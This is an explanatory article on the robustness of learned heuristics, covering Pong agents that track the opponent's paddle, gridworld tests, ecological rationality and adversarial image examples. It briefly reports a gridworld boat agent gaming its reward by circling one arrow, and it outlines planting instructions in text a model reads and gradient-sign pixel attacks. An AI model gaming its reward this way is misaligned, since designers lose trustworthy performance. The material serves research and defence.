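# Robustness of Learned Heuristics to Adversarially Constructed Environments

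## What a learned heuristic is and what an adversary can change

A heuristic is a rule for making decisions from a few cues while ignoring the rest of the available information. A cue is a feature of the input that the rule uses as a sign of something else. A traveller who picks the fuller of two restaurants without reading either menu is using the crowd as a sign of good food. Machine-learning models pick up similar rules in training, and these often work well when conditions resemble those in training. They may work badly when someone else arranges the conditions, just as the owner of the emptier restaurant could mislead the traveller by filling tables with relatives. Research on the robustness of learned heuristics to adversarially constructed environments concerns when a person or program that controls a model's inputs, opponents, rewards, choices or reading matter can exploit the model's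 rules to make it perform badly.

Mukherjee and Chang (2024) compare two psychological traditions of thinking about heuristics in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*. Herbert Simon, and later Gerd Gigerenzer, treated heuristics as sensible tools for a world too complex to analyze fully. This tradition includes ecological rationality, the view that a decision rule is good or bad only relative to the environment it is used in. In the other tradition, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the predictable errors that heuristics cause. Mukherjee and Chang point out that calling a heuristic's result an error assumes somebody could have done the full analysis. When nobody could, a heuristic may still be better than guessing.

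A learned heuristic is a shortcut that a model acquired because it improved its training score, without anyone programming it in. Mukherjee and Chang describe two ways this can happen. First, a shortcut may score better than any careful play the model has the capacity for. A small program that trains on a hundred-dimensional version of chess may have to rely on shortcuts, while a large one that trains on noughts and crosses can learn the best moves. Second, a model may absorb shortcuts from human writing. This also fits the definition, because copying human shortcuts improves the score of a model trained to predict human text. Mukherjee and Chang tested for the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating two facts together as more likely than one of them alone because the pair resembles the person described. A language model of that period never made the error on lightly disguised versions of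 the textbook problem, but made it in 73% and 96% of trials on two newly written variants. Those rates are now out of date.

### The Pong agents

The clearest small example comes from Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, in which a player slides a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. The player here is an agent, meaning a system that acts. Most agents in later sections are language models that use tools such as a browser, but this one is a neural network that controls the paddle. Its policy maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is written π(s) and gives a probability for each action when the screen is in state s. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the score, which is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to +21. *Memento 3* (2026), which tries language-model agents on Pong, uses the same scoring.

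Agents trained this way easily beat the built-in opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that make decisions from named quantities, using a decision tree that a person can read. The tree for Pong depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and made little use of the ball. Until then, nobody had reason to doubt that agents won by watching the ball, though they had been beating the opponent for years.

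The reason is that the game's program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the positions of the ball and the paddle every tenth frame over 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle returns the ball and scores points.

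To check the suspected rule, the researchers hid the opponent's paddle while letting it play on. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for the readable agents and for ordinary neural networks. Importance maps, which colour the parts of the screen that affect a network's decision, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable. When the researchers removed the opponent from the objects that the readable agent could use, the agent learned to play both the normal game and the one with the hidden paddle. The ball is therefore enough to play by, although the original agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle.

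A gentler change does nearly as much damage. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that edits the memory of Atari games as they run, and used it to make a "lazy" Pong opponent, which stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged 16.0 on the original game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so the altered game is winnable. Human players went from −13.7 to −12.2, but these figures come from a handful of people who were bad at Pong. The agent ended up about level with them, so its final score is less informative than its 28.6-point drop under a change that barely affected people's scores.

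Not every network relied so heavily on the paddle. In a follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six algorithms against the lazy opponent. Five did far worse than in the original game, with DQN falling from 19 to −15. IMPALA, which uses a different network, fell only from 9 to 6, though it had played the original game less well than most of the others. Training on Pong therefore tends to produce the paddle rule, but a different design can apparently avoid most of it.

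### Distribution shift and adversaries

A model's typical conditions are the situations it trained on, or others drawn the same way. For these agents, they are games against the opponent that Atari's programmers wrote, long before the agents existed and with no agent's rule in mind. A distribution shift is a change from typical conditions that nobody chose in order to harm the model. For example, if a publisher reissued Pong with an opponent that moves less, to make the game easier for children, the old agents would fail because of a distribution shift. Freezing the paddle is a different case, because the researchers made that change with the suspected rule in mind, in order to diagnose it.

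An adversary is a person or program that chooses what the model encounters in order to make it err or to serve some other goal. An adversary who knew the paddle rule would probably do more than keep the opponent's paddle still. That paddle has nothing to do while the ball travels towards the agent, so the adversary could move it to whichever end of the screen is further from the ball. A frozen paddle is sometimes in the right place by luck, but a paddle moved this way never would be.

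Shifts alone can badly hurt an agent's performance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid puzzles for testing agents. One has a bridge across a lake of lava, and reaching the far side earns 50 points, minus one for every step. The agents trained for a million steps with the bridge in one place and were then tested with it moved one cell up or down at random. Rainbow and A2C, both recent algorithms at the time, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the moved bridge. Some agents walked straight into the lava, and others bumped against the same wall until time ran out.

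### Average loss and worst-case loss

The difference between bad luck and a deliberate opponent shows up in how one averages. Write x for a case the model may meet, such as a rally, an image, or a web page together with a user's request. Write D for the typical conditions that cases come from, and ℓ(π, x) for the loss of policy π on case x, for instance 1 for a missed ball and 0 for a return. The average loss is

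A(π) = E[ ℓ(π, x) ], with x from D,

where E means the average over cases. This is what an ordinary test score estimates. For an adversary one more ingredient is necessary: C(x), the set of cases into which the adversary may turn x, including x itself. The worst-case loss is then

W(π) = E[ max of ℓ(π, x′) over all x′ in C(x) ], with x from D.

W is the average result when the adversary makes the most harmful allowed change to each typical case. The adversary may always leave a case unchanged, so W is never smaller than A, but it can be far larger. Suppose an agent's path over the lava works when the bridge moves up and fails when it moves down. If the bridge moves up or down at random, the agent fails half the time. An adversary who has watched the agent moves the bridge down every time, so the agent always fails.

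The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary sees each case before choosing a change. An adversary who must choose one change for all cases, such as a single sticker design to put on every road sign, can do at most as much damage and usually less.

Testing any one change in C(x) gives only a lower bound on W. PPO lost 28.6 points to the lazy opponent, for example, and might well lose more to one that misplaced its paddle on purpose. W also depends heavily on which changes C(x) includes. If the adversary may hide the ball as well as the paddle, every player loses, and we learn nothing from W about the rule under test. For this reason, researchers who study games prefer exploitability, which measures how much a policy loses against the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with optimal play.

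Blüml and colleagues note that researchers in robust reinforcement learning often train for a low W directly. Their own complaint is that agents already fail on changes that make a game easier, and these failures can be found without a worst-case search. It seems right to test for these failures first, but the worst case is no less relevant for an agent that will meet people with something to gain from its failure.

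### What a threat model states

W is meaningless until C(x) is specified, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a description of what the adversary knows, what it can alter, what it wants and how often it may try.

Adversaries differ in what they know, what they want and how many times they can try. Some have a full copy of the network's weights, some can only send it inputs and see the answers, and some have only a general idea of how such models behave. An adversary who needs a particular mistake, such as the purchase of his own product, has a harder job than one who is content with any mistake. Repeated tries can make even an unreliable attack likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

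As for what the adversary can alter, there are five main possibilities:

- The input itself, such as the pixels of an image, often by amounts too small for a person to see.
- The moves of an opponent, in a game or a negotiation, with the rules left as they were.
- The rewards that a learner receives, which shape the policy it ends up with.
- The presentation of options: their order, labels or default settings, while the options stay the same.
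- The text a model reads, where an outsider can plant false facts or sentences that the model will take for instructions.

Rewards can be flawed without an adversary. In another of the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a race track, and the agents learned to move back and forth over one arrow without finishing a lap. The agent is exploiting a mistake by the designers, so this failure falls outside a threat model, which covers cases where somebody exploits the agent.

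### The friend-or-foe rooms

In another puzzle from the same set, we can calculate exactly how much the adversary's knowledge matters. An agent enters a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the white room, the reward is placed at random. In the green room, a friend guesses the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe makes the same guess and puts the reward in the box the agent seems less likely to open.

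Let p be the probability that the agent opens the left box, and let the reward be worth 1. Suppose that the friend and foe are perfect predictors who know p but cannot predict the outcome of a random choice. The friend puts the reward in the box the agent is more likely to open, so the agent earns the larger of p and 1 − p on average. The foe uses the less likely box, which reduces the average to the smaller of the two. In the white room, the reward is in the left box with probability q, so the agent earns pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) on average.

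| Agent's rule | Friend | Random | Foe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left (p = 1) | 1 | q | 0 |
| Left nine times in ten (p = 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.8q | 0.1 |
| Coin flip (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Against a perfect foe, a fully predictable rule earns nothing and a coin flip earns half the reward on average, which is the most any rule can guarantee in that room. If the foe could see the coin land before placing the reward, the coin flip would also earn nothing. With the friend, the coin flip earns only half of what is offered, and in the white room it does worse than always opening the better box whenever q differs from one half.

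The foe that Leike and colleagues programmed is weaker than this. It keeps a running average of the agent's past choices, with more weight on recent ones. An agent that alternated left and right would beat it almost every time. After the agent goes left, the average tilts towards left, so the foe hides the reward on the right, where the agent goes next. A perfect foe would predict the alternation and leave the agent with nothing. The robustness of the same fixed rule therefore depends on which foe the threat model assumes.

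The trained agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not alternate. A2C learned to choose at random where it had to, and came close to the best possible result for a memoryless agent in all three rooms. In the red room, Rainbow instead relied on the random moves its algorithm makes during training in order to explore. It learned to walk up into the wall and wait for one of those moves to carry it to a box. This kept it unpredictable for a while, but the training schedule gradually cut the share of random moves to one in a hundred, and the rule then worked poorly.

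## Why simple rules succeed in the environments they fit

The same rule, always opening the left box, earned the full reward in the friend's room and nothing in the foe's. Herbert Simon had made the general point in 1956. *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022) recounts that he doubted real organisms come anywhere near the optimal choices of economic theory, and suggested that they get by because regularities in their environments make simpler methods good enough. Simon later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because studying one blade alone cannot explain how scissors cut.

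In the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues in the ABC Research Group began working out which simple rules people use and which environments suit each rule. Gigerenzer (2024) explains in *The rationality wars* that he coined "ecological rationality" because others had changed the meaning of Simon's phrase "bounded rationality". Economists used it to mean optimizing under constraints, and psychologists used it to mean irrationality.

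Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the idea with an experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker. He gave people a candle, some matches and a box of thumbtacks, and asked them to mount the candle on a wall so that no wax would drip on the table. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, but people tended to try other things because they thought of the box as a container. Out of the same habit, someone with a loose screw reaches for a screwdriver without testing every tool in the toolbox. The habit works well in a workshop, but Duncker chose his puzzle because the habit makes it harder to solve.

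### Take-the-best and tallying

The ABC group wrote its heuristics as exact procedures so a computer could run them and compare them with statistical methods. Take-the-best and tallying are two of the simplest. Suppose someone must say which of two towns has more people, and knows only whether each has an airport, a university, fast trains and a theatre.

The validity of a cue is the share of cases in which it points to the right answer, out of those in which it points to any answer at all. If R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, then

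v = R / (R + W).

If exactly one town in each of a hundred pairs has a university, and that town is the larger one in 80 of the pairs, the university cue has a validity of 0.8. Pairs in which both towns or neither town has a university do not count, because the cue cannot tell the two towns apart.

| Cue | Validity | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 0.9 | no | no |
| University | 0.8 | yes | no |
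| Fast trains | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Theatre | 0.6 | no | yes |

Take-the-best checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that separates the towns, and picks the town that has it. Here the airport cue does not separate the towns but the university cue favours A, so the rule picks A without checking the trains or the theatre. Tallying ignores validity and counts the cues each town has. A has one and B has two, so tallying picks B.

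Whether take-the-best or tallying does better depends on the relative sizes of the best weights for the cues. Suppose the best weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than all the later ones put together, so the later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, and take-the-best always gives the same answer as the full weighted sum. If the best weights are equal, tallying matches the weighted sum instead. Redundancy also favours simple rules. If nearly every town with an airport also has a university, checking for the university after the airport adds little. Hertwig and colleagues list the spread of the weights and the overlap between cues among the features of an environment that determine how well simple rules do.

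### Bias, variance and noise

Simple rules can also do better than the full calculation. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) review such results in *Homo Heuristicus* and conclude that using less information and computation can improve accuracy. A person with more information could ignore some of it, but they would have to learn which parts to ignore, and with only a few past cases to learn from, they would often get this wrong.

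Imagine that many people each fit the same kind of rule to a different sample of past cases. Their predictions for a new case will differ somewhat. The average squared error of those predictions splits into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between people's average prediction and the expected outcome. Variance measures how widely their predictions scatter around that average because each person saw different cases. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted.

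A biased rule can predict better than an unbiased one when there are few past cases to learn from. Suppose a cue x is either +1 or −1, and the outcome is 0.8x plus random noise with mean zero and variance 1. A simple rule predicts x itself, which gives the cue a weight of 1 without using any data. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is zero, so its expected squared error, including the noise variance of 1, is 1.04. Estimating the weight by least squares from n past cases removes the bias but adds a variance of 1/n, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1/n. With ten cases this is 1.10, which is worse than the simple rule. The two methods tie at 25 cases, and with a hundred cases least squares does better, with an error of 1.01.

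As Hertwig and colleagues note, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported in 1974 that equal weights predicted better than weights fitted by least squares under some conditions. Take-the-best also has little room for variance, because it takes only the order of the cues from the data.

This argument is strongest when data are scarce. The Pong agents in the previous section played a very large number of rallies, so variance probably explains little of why they followed the opponent's paddle.

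The argument also holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the true weight changes from 0.8 to −0.8, the lazy forecaster's squared bias rises from 0.04 to 3.24. The careful forecaster with a hundred old cases does little better, with a squared bias of 2.56 plus a variance of 0.01. Low variance protects against unlucky samples but not against someone who changes what the cue means.

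### What the two camps dispute

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's heuristics and biases programme deserves more credit than its rivals tend to give it. Its main discovery was that people's judgments err in a consistent direction. Random errors would partly cancel out across a crowd, but errors that lean the same way can be predicted and therefore exploited. The conjunction fallacy, such as judging someone more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, is also a difficult case for anyone who thinks a rule is good or bad only relative to an environment, because feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers in any environment.

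Gigerenzer, who says he writes as a contestant in the debate, replies by citing Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder's finding that even twelve-year-olds understand that a part cannot be larger than the whole. If so, the adults' mistake may have a lot to do with how the problem is worded. He also questions whether some of the biases exist. In one well-known study, people misjudged how often letters occur in various positions in words, supposedly because they went by how easily examples came to mind. His group repeated the study and found no such systematic bias. He says this is the only attempt to repeat it, so the evidence against it comes from one team with a stake in the answer.

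Gigerenzer disagrees with Tversky and Kahneman about the standard for judging people's decisions. Tversky and Kahneman measured people against logic and probability theory, and attributed any gap to a flaw in the mind. Gigerenzer argues that these standards apply only when every possible outcome could be listed in advance. He points out that Leonard Savage, who axiomatized expected utility theory, thought it ridiculous to apply the theory outside such small worlds. An entrepreneur with a new product can't list every outcome, so the only sensible test of a rule is how well it works.

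The ecological camp seems right about the standard for most everyday decisions, but its case for trusting simple rules depends on how often those rules mislead people. If puzzles in which a familiar cue points the wrong way are rare outside the laboratory, failing them does little harm. The case is much weaker when somebody stands to gain from making such situations common.

### When someone else controls the cue

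Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. On a beach with street lamps behind it, the same rule takes them inland. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that used to lead an animal to a good choice leads it to a bad one after a rapid change in its surroundings. Nobody put up the lamps to harm the turtles, so this is a distribution shift. The cuckoo is closer to an adversary. Reed warblers bring more food when they hear more begging, and a single cuckoo chick calls like a whole brood of warblers. The chick does not plan this, but natural selection has fitted its call to the host's rule.

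The philosopher Kim Sterelny thought that the case for simple rules would break down when people compete with rivals. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote in 2003. Hertwig and colleagues answer that rivals make the world less predictable, and that unpredictability favours simple rules. An elaborate strategy such as playing a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others', is only sure to be the best choice if the opponents play it too. In support, Hertwig and colleagues cite a tournament by Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig in which ten strategies played one another in randomly drawn games across 969 environments. One simple strategy, Level-1, picks the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent moved at random.

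The tournament is a good answer to the worry that social life is too complicated for simple rules, but it does less to answer Sterelny's worry about liars. One of its scoring methods matches each strategy with the opponent that hurts it most, but that opponent comes from the same list of ten, and each pair meets only once. Nobody in the tournament studied Level-1 and then designed a game or an opponent to beat it.

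#### How much fakery a cue can survive

It is possible to work out how much deception a cue can take. Go back to the university cue, which is right in 80% of the pairs where it gives an answer. Now suppose that small towns learn that people judge size this way, and some of them put up a sign reading "university" on an empty office block. Let f be the share of cases that are faked, and let the cue be wrong in every one of them. In the remaining cases it is still right 80% of the time, so its validity falls to

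v(f) = 0.8(1 − f).

With two towns to choose from, guessing is right half the time. Setting 0.8(1 − f) equal to 0.5 gives f = 0.375, so the cue is no better than guessing when three cases in eight are fake. For a cue whose original validity is v, the threshold is f = 1 − 1/(2v). A cue that starts at 0.9 beats guessing until about 44% of cases are fake, and one that starts at 0.6 does so only until about 17%.

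| Share of cases faked | Validity of the cue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.125 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |

Someone who keeps checking how well each cue works should react long before three in eight cases are fake. If the fakers haven't tampered with the fast-train cue, it becomes more accurate than the university cue once more than one in eight cases is fake, and take-the-best should then check it first.

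When the share of fake cases passes 0.375, the cue becomes informative again because it is wrong more often than right. If half the cases are fake, a person who picks the town without a university is right 60% of the time. More fakes always do more harm to people who follow a fixed rule. If people watch the results and adjust, though, the fakers do the most harm by stopping at 0.375, where following the cue or reversing it is no better than guessing.

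An average can also hide the damage. If one case in a hundred is fake, validity drops from 0.80 to 0.792, which few people would notice. But one fake case may be enough for an adversary if it involves a large purchase.

An adversary's influence also depends on the rule. With take-the-best, an adversary who controls the top cue decides every case in which that cue separates the options. With tallying, reversing one cue shifts the balance by two points, so a lead of three or more survives. This protection fails when an adversary can slightly shift many cues at once, as with image classifiers that add up many weak cues.

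#### Referees and deliberate falls

In professional basketball, the referee should call an offensive foul when an attacker runs into a defender who is already in a legal position. The referee has a moment to decide, and a defender who is hit hard tends to fall, so falling is a useful cue. Defenders know this, and some fall on purpose.

*Deception and decision making in professional basketball* (Morgulev, Azar and colleagues, 2014) studied over 500 such collisions from one season of Israel's top league, using experts who judged each one from video. A follow-up, *Searching for Judgment Biases Among Elite Basketball Referees* (Morgulev, Azar and colleagues, 2018), gives the breakdown. The defender fell in 250 cases and stayed on his feet in 251. The experts judged 65% of the falls to be deliberate. Referees called a foul in 48 of the 250 falls, or 19.2%.

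When defenders stayed standing, referees called fouls on 3% of collisions, while the experts thought 23.1% deserved one, according to a university press release, *Are 'flops' a success in basketball?* (2014). That is about 8 calls where the experts would have made 58. The experts could rewatch the collisions in slow motion as often as they liked, which explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

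Falling on purpose did not work well either. According to the release, it won a foul less than 10% of the time, and otherwise left the defender on the floor while his team played on with four players. The researchers concluded that deliberate falls hurt the defending team overall. A rough calculation suggests that referees called fouls on at least a third of the falls that the experts thought genuine, so they must have used something besides the fall itself to decide.

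*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Tambe and colleagues, 2021) summarises the study as finding that referees responded to faked falls by calling fewer fouls when defenders fell. As a result, they made fewer wrong calls but missed more real fouls. The data come from a single season, so they can show that referees were stricter than the experts but not that referees became stricter over time. Still, a referee who distrusts falls faces a trade-off, rewarding fewer fakes but also denying fouls to some defenders who were really knocked down.

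### A simple rule that is hard to exploit

In a surprisingly wide range of games, a player who simply copies whoever did better in the previous round does not lose, even to an opponent who knows the rule. *Unbeatable Imitation*, a working paper by Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), traces the idea to an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a simulated market with two competing firms. On average, the human players easily beat every program except the one that followed this rule.

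The three economists then proved a general result, which they published in a journal as *Unbeatable imitation* (2012). It concerns symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and payoffs, repeated without end. The imitator copies the opponent's last action if it earned more than his own, and otherwise repeats himself. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's first move, never makes a mistake, and wants only to get as far ahead as possible. Write π(x, y) for the payoff to a player who chooses x against y. The opponent's lead in a round is then

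Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x).

The theorem is that, in games with finitely many actions, the opponent's total lead can grow without limit if and only if the game has a set of actions in which every action loses to another in the set, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the imitator starts with rock. The opponent plays paper and wins. The imitator copies paper, so the opponent plays scissors and wins again, then rock, and so on forever. Without the cycle, this strategy would fail. To increase her lead, the opponent has to play an action that beats the imitator's current one, and the imitator then adopts it. She can't get him to return to a weaker action by playing badly, because he copies only success. With a finite number of actions, the opponent can keep winning forever only if some chain of actions, each beating the one before, leads back to its starting point.

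The game of chicken is an example without a cycle. Two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both go straight, they crash and get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Against an imitator who starts by swerving, the opponent can go straight once and take a lead of 3. From the next round on, the imitator goes straight too, and the opponent can never increase that lead.

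A companion paper, *Once Beaten, Never Again* (2012), shows that in many games the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. This holds for every symmetric game with two actions, and for several standard models of competing firms and shared resources. In these games, each action x can be given a fixed strength f(x) such that Δ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y). The imitator switches only to stronger actions. If the strengths are 0, 2 and 5 and the imitator starts at 0, the opponent can gain 5 at once, or 2 and then 3, for a total of 5 either way.

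Copying without looking at results is much weaker. The same paper gives a three-action game in which tit-for-tat, which always repeats the opponent's last move, loses without limit. The opponent repeats a three-round cycle, giving up one point in each of the first two rounds and taking ten in the third. This cycle fails against the imitator, who never leaves the strongest action once he has reached it.

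*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2022) extends the result to larger groups. The result holds when every subset of the actions contains one whose user never earns less than anyone else, provided all players choose from that subset. In such games, the imitator's long-run average payoff is at least as high as every other player's. The main example is the public goods game, in which people can pay into a common pot that benefits everybody equally. Those who pay nothing always earn more than those who pay, so an imitator who meets a free rider soon stops paying too.

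This example also shows that an "unbeatable" rule can still do badly. An imitator who stops contributing is never behind, but if everyone does the same, the pot is empty. In chicken, an opponent who goes straight in every round holds the imitator to 0 for ever, when both could have had 3. She also gets 0, so her lead stays at 3. The theorem limits how far ahead an opponent can get but not how much harm she can do, so an adversary willing to accept low payoffs herself can still ruin the imitator.

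The imitator must also see what each player actually earned. He copies his opponent when she does better, and in these games she cannot do better without showing him a better move. If she could hide her winnings, she could go straight in every round while he kept swerving, and her lead would grow by 3 each time.

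## How training produces rules that small chosen changes can break

Take-the-best and imitation are short enough to write down, so anyone can see which cues they use. An image classifier, which labels pictures as cats, trucks and so on, contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and nobody specifies which cues it should use. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the average error on labelled pictures. This makes the classifier rely more on any cue that lowers the error, even if people cannot see the cue and an adversary could easily fake it.

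In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a trained neural network labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, which made the network mislabel them. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Other networks also mislabelled many of these pictures, even networks trained on different photographs. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy attributed the errors to how closely networks resemble weighted sums.

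In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped adversarial examples with other failures under the name shortcut learning. They defined a shortcut as a rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. A classifier that has seen cows only in meadows may learn to rely on grass, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The Pong agents' paddle rule is another shortcut. The cow example is a case of distribution shift because such a photo can occur in ordinary use, whereas adversarial examples hardly ever arise by accident.

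### How tiny changes add up

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. These numbers are usually stored in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers often let the adversary change every number by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from trucks with a weighted sum,

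score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and answers "cat" when the score is positive. Let every weight be either +0.02 or −0.02. An adversary who knows the weights lowers each number that has a positive weight and raises each number that has a negative one. All the effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel out. The score then typically moves by only

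√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035.

The chosen change lowers a cat picture's score from 1.5 to −0.43, so the classifier labels it a truck. Random changes of the same size leave the score at about 1.5. The chosen change moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as a random one, and a photograph with four times as many pixels would double that ratio. Testing a classifier on noisy pictures therefore reveals little about what an adversary could do to it.

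Goodfellow and his co-authors used this to attack real networks. For each number in a picture, they calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then changed all the numbers at once in those directions, each by the same small amount. A network, though not itself a weighted sum, often behaves like one when a picture changes slightly.

### One strong cue and many weak ones

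The arithmetic assumes a classifier that spreads its weight over thousands of inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model in which training favors such a classifier. Each case has a label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong cue, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak cues follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

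With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak cue has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. Tallying gains the same advantage by counting many cues. A classifier trained to make few errors will rely on the average because it is right more often than the strong cue.

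An adversary who can shift every input by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, can move the average of the weak cues from 0.03y to −0.03y. This reduces the average's accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong cue is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

A cleverer classifier might hope to use both kinds of cue and be safe as well, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that it cannot. Robust accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier still gets right after the adversary's worst allowed change. Their theorem is that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

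δp / (1 − p).

The reason is that the strong cue and the weak cues sometimes point to different classes, and the right response depends on whether an adversary is present. Without an adversary, the cues conflict when the strong cue is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, so following it is a mistake. When an adversary has flipped the weak cues, the cues conflict when the strong cue is right, which happens 95% of the time, so following it is correct. The inputs look the same either way, so the classifier cannot tell whether an adversary is present. If it follows the strong cue in a share s of conflicts and the weak cues in all other cases, its ordinary accuracy falls by 0.05s and its robust accuracy is 0.95s.

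| Conflicts in which the classifier follows the strong cue | Ordinary accuracy, at most | Robust accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

Raising ordinary accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robust accuracy by 76 points. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution the cases are drawn from, not from an unlucky sample. Changing the training goal does help. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues show that minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% ordinary accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the worst-case loss gives p (here 95%) for both.

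#### Objections to the model

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, also from 2018, disputes whether the model's attacks count as adversarial examples. Its definition requires more than a changed input and a wrong answer, though the paper allows that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. The objection seems fair, because after the shift the weak cues look exactly as they would in the other class. In the example above, a perfect statistician who saw a typical altered case, with no hint of an adversary, would favour the wrong class by more than three million to one, so it's a little harsh to call the error a flaw in the classifier.

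The label of a photograph, however, depends on which animal was photographed, and people can still see the cat in the altered picture. The model therefore describes photographs well only if they contain many weak cues that a network can use and people ignore.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes a different objection. Pictures from different classes that lie very close together are too rare to appear in standard test sets, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust, and the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. This may well be right, but ordinary training may still not find such a classifier. If several rules make equally few errors on ordinary pictures, the average error doesn't favour the one that is hardest to break.

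### Learning from wrong labels

To find out whether photographs really contain such cues, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained networks on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label. They define a feature as any function f(x) that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

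E[ y f(x) ] > 0,

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still tends to agree after the adversary's worst change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so it has no reason to prefer robust features.

The researchers first trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training picture, they then picked a different class as the target, altered the picture slightly until the network gave it the target label, and relabelled it as that class. They limited the total change to a length of 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per colour value if spread evenly. A person looking at the new training set would see normal cats labelled as deer, dogs labelled as frogs, and so on.

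If the alterations were meaningless, a new network trained only on these pictures should learn nothing that helps it classify unaltered pictures with correct labels. The table gives its accuracy on unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that sorts animals into nine broad groups.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-group ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
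| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because every training image that looked like a cat was labeled "deer". A network that had learned from what people see would have called the test cats deer and scored close to zero. The trained network got 43.7% right, and only the tiny alterations to the training images could have taught it the correct labels.

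Other researchers found limits to this result. Gabriel Goh showed that when the target labels are random, the alterations also slightly strengthen the visible features, so the new network can learn a little from those. That can't explain the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, so non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples but not the only one.

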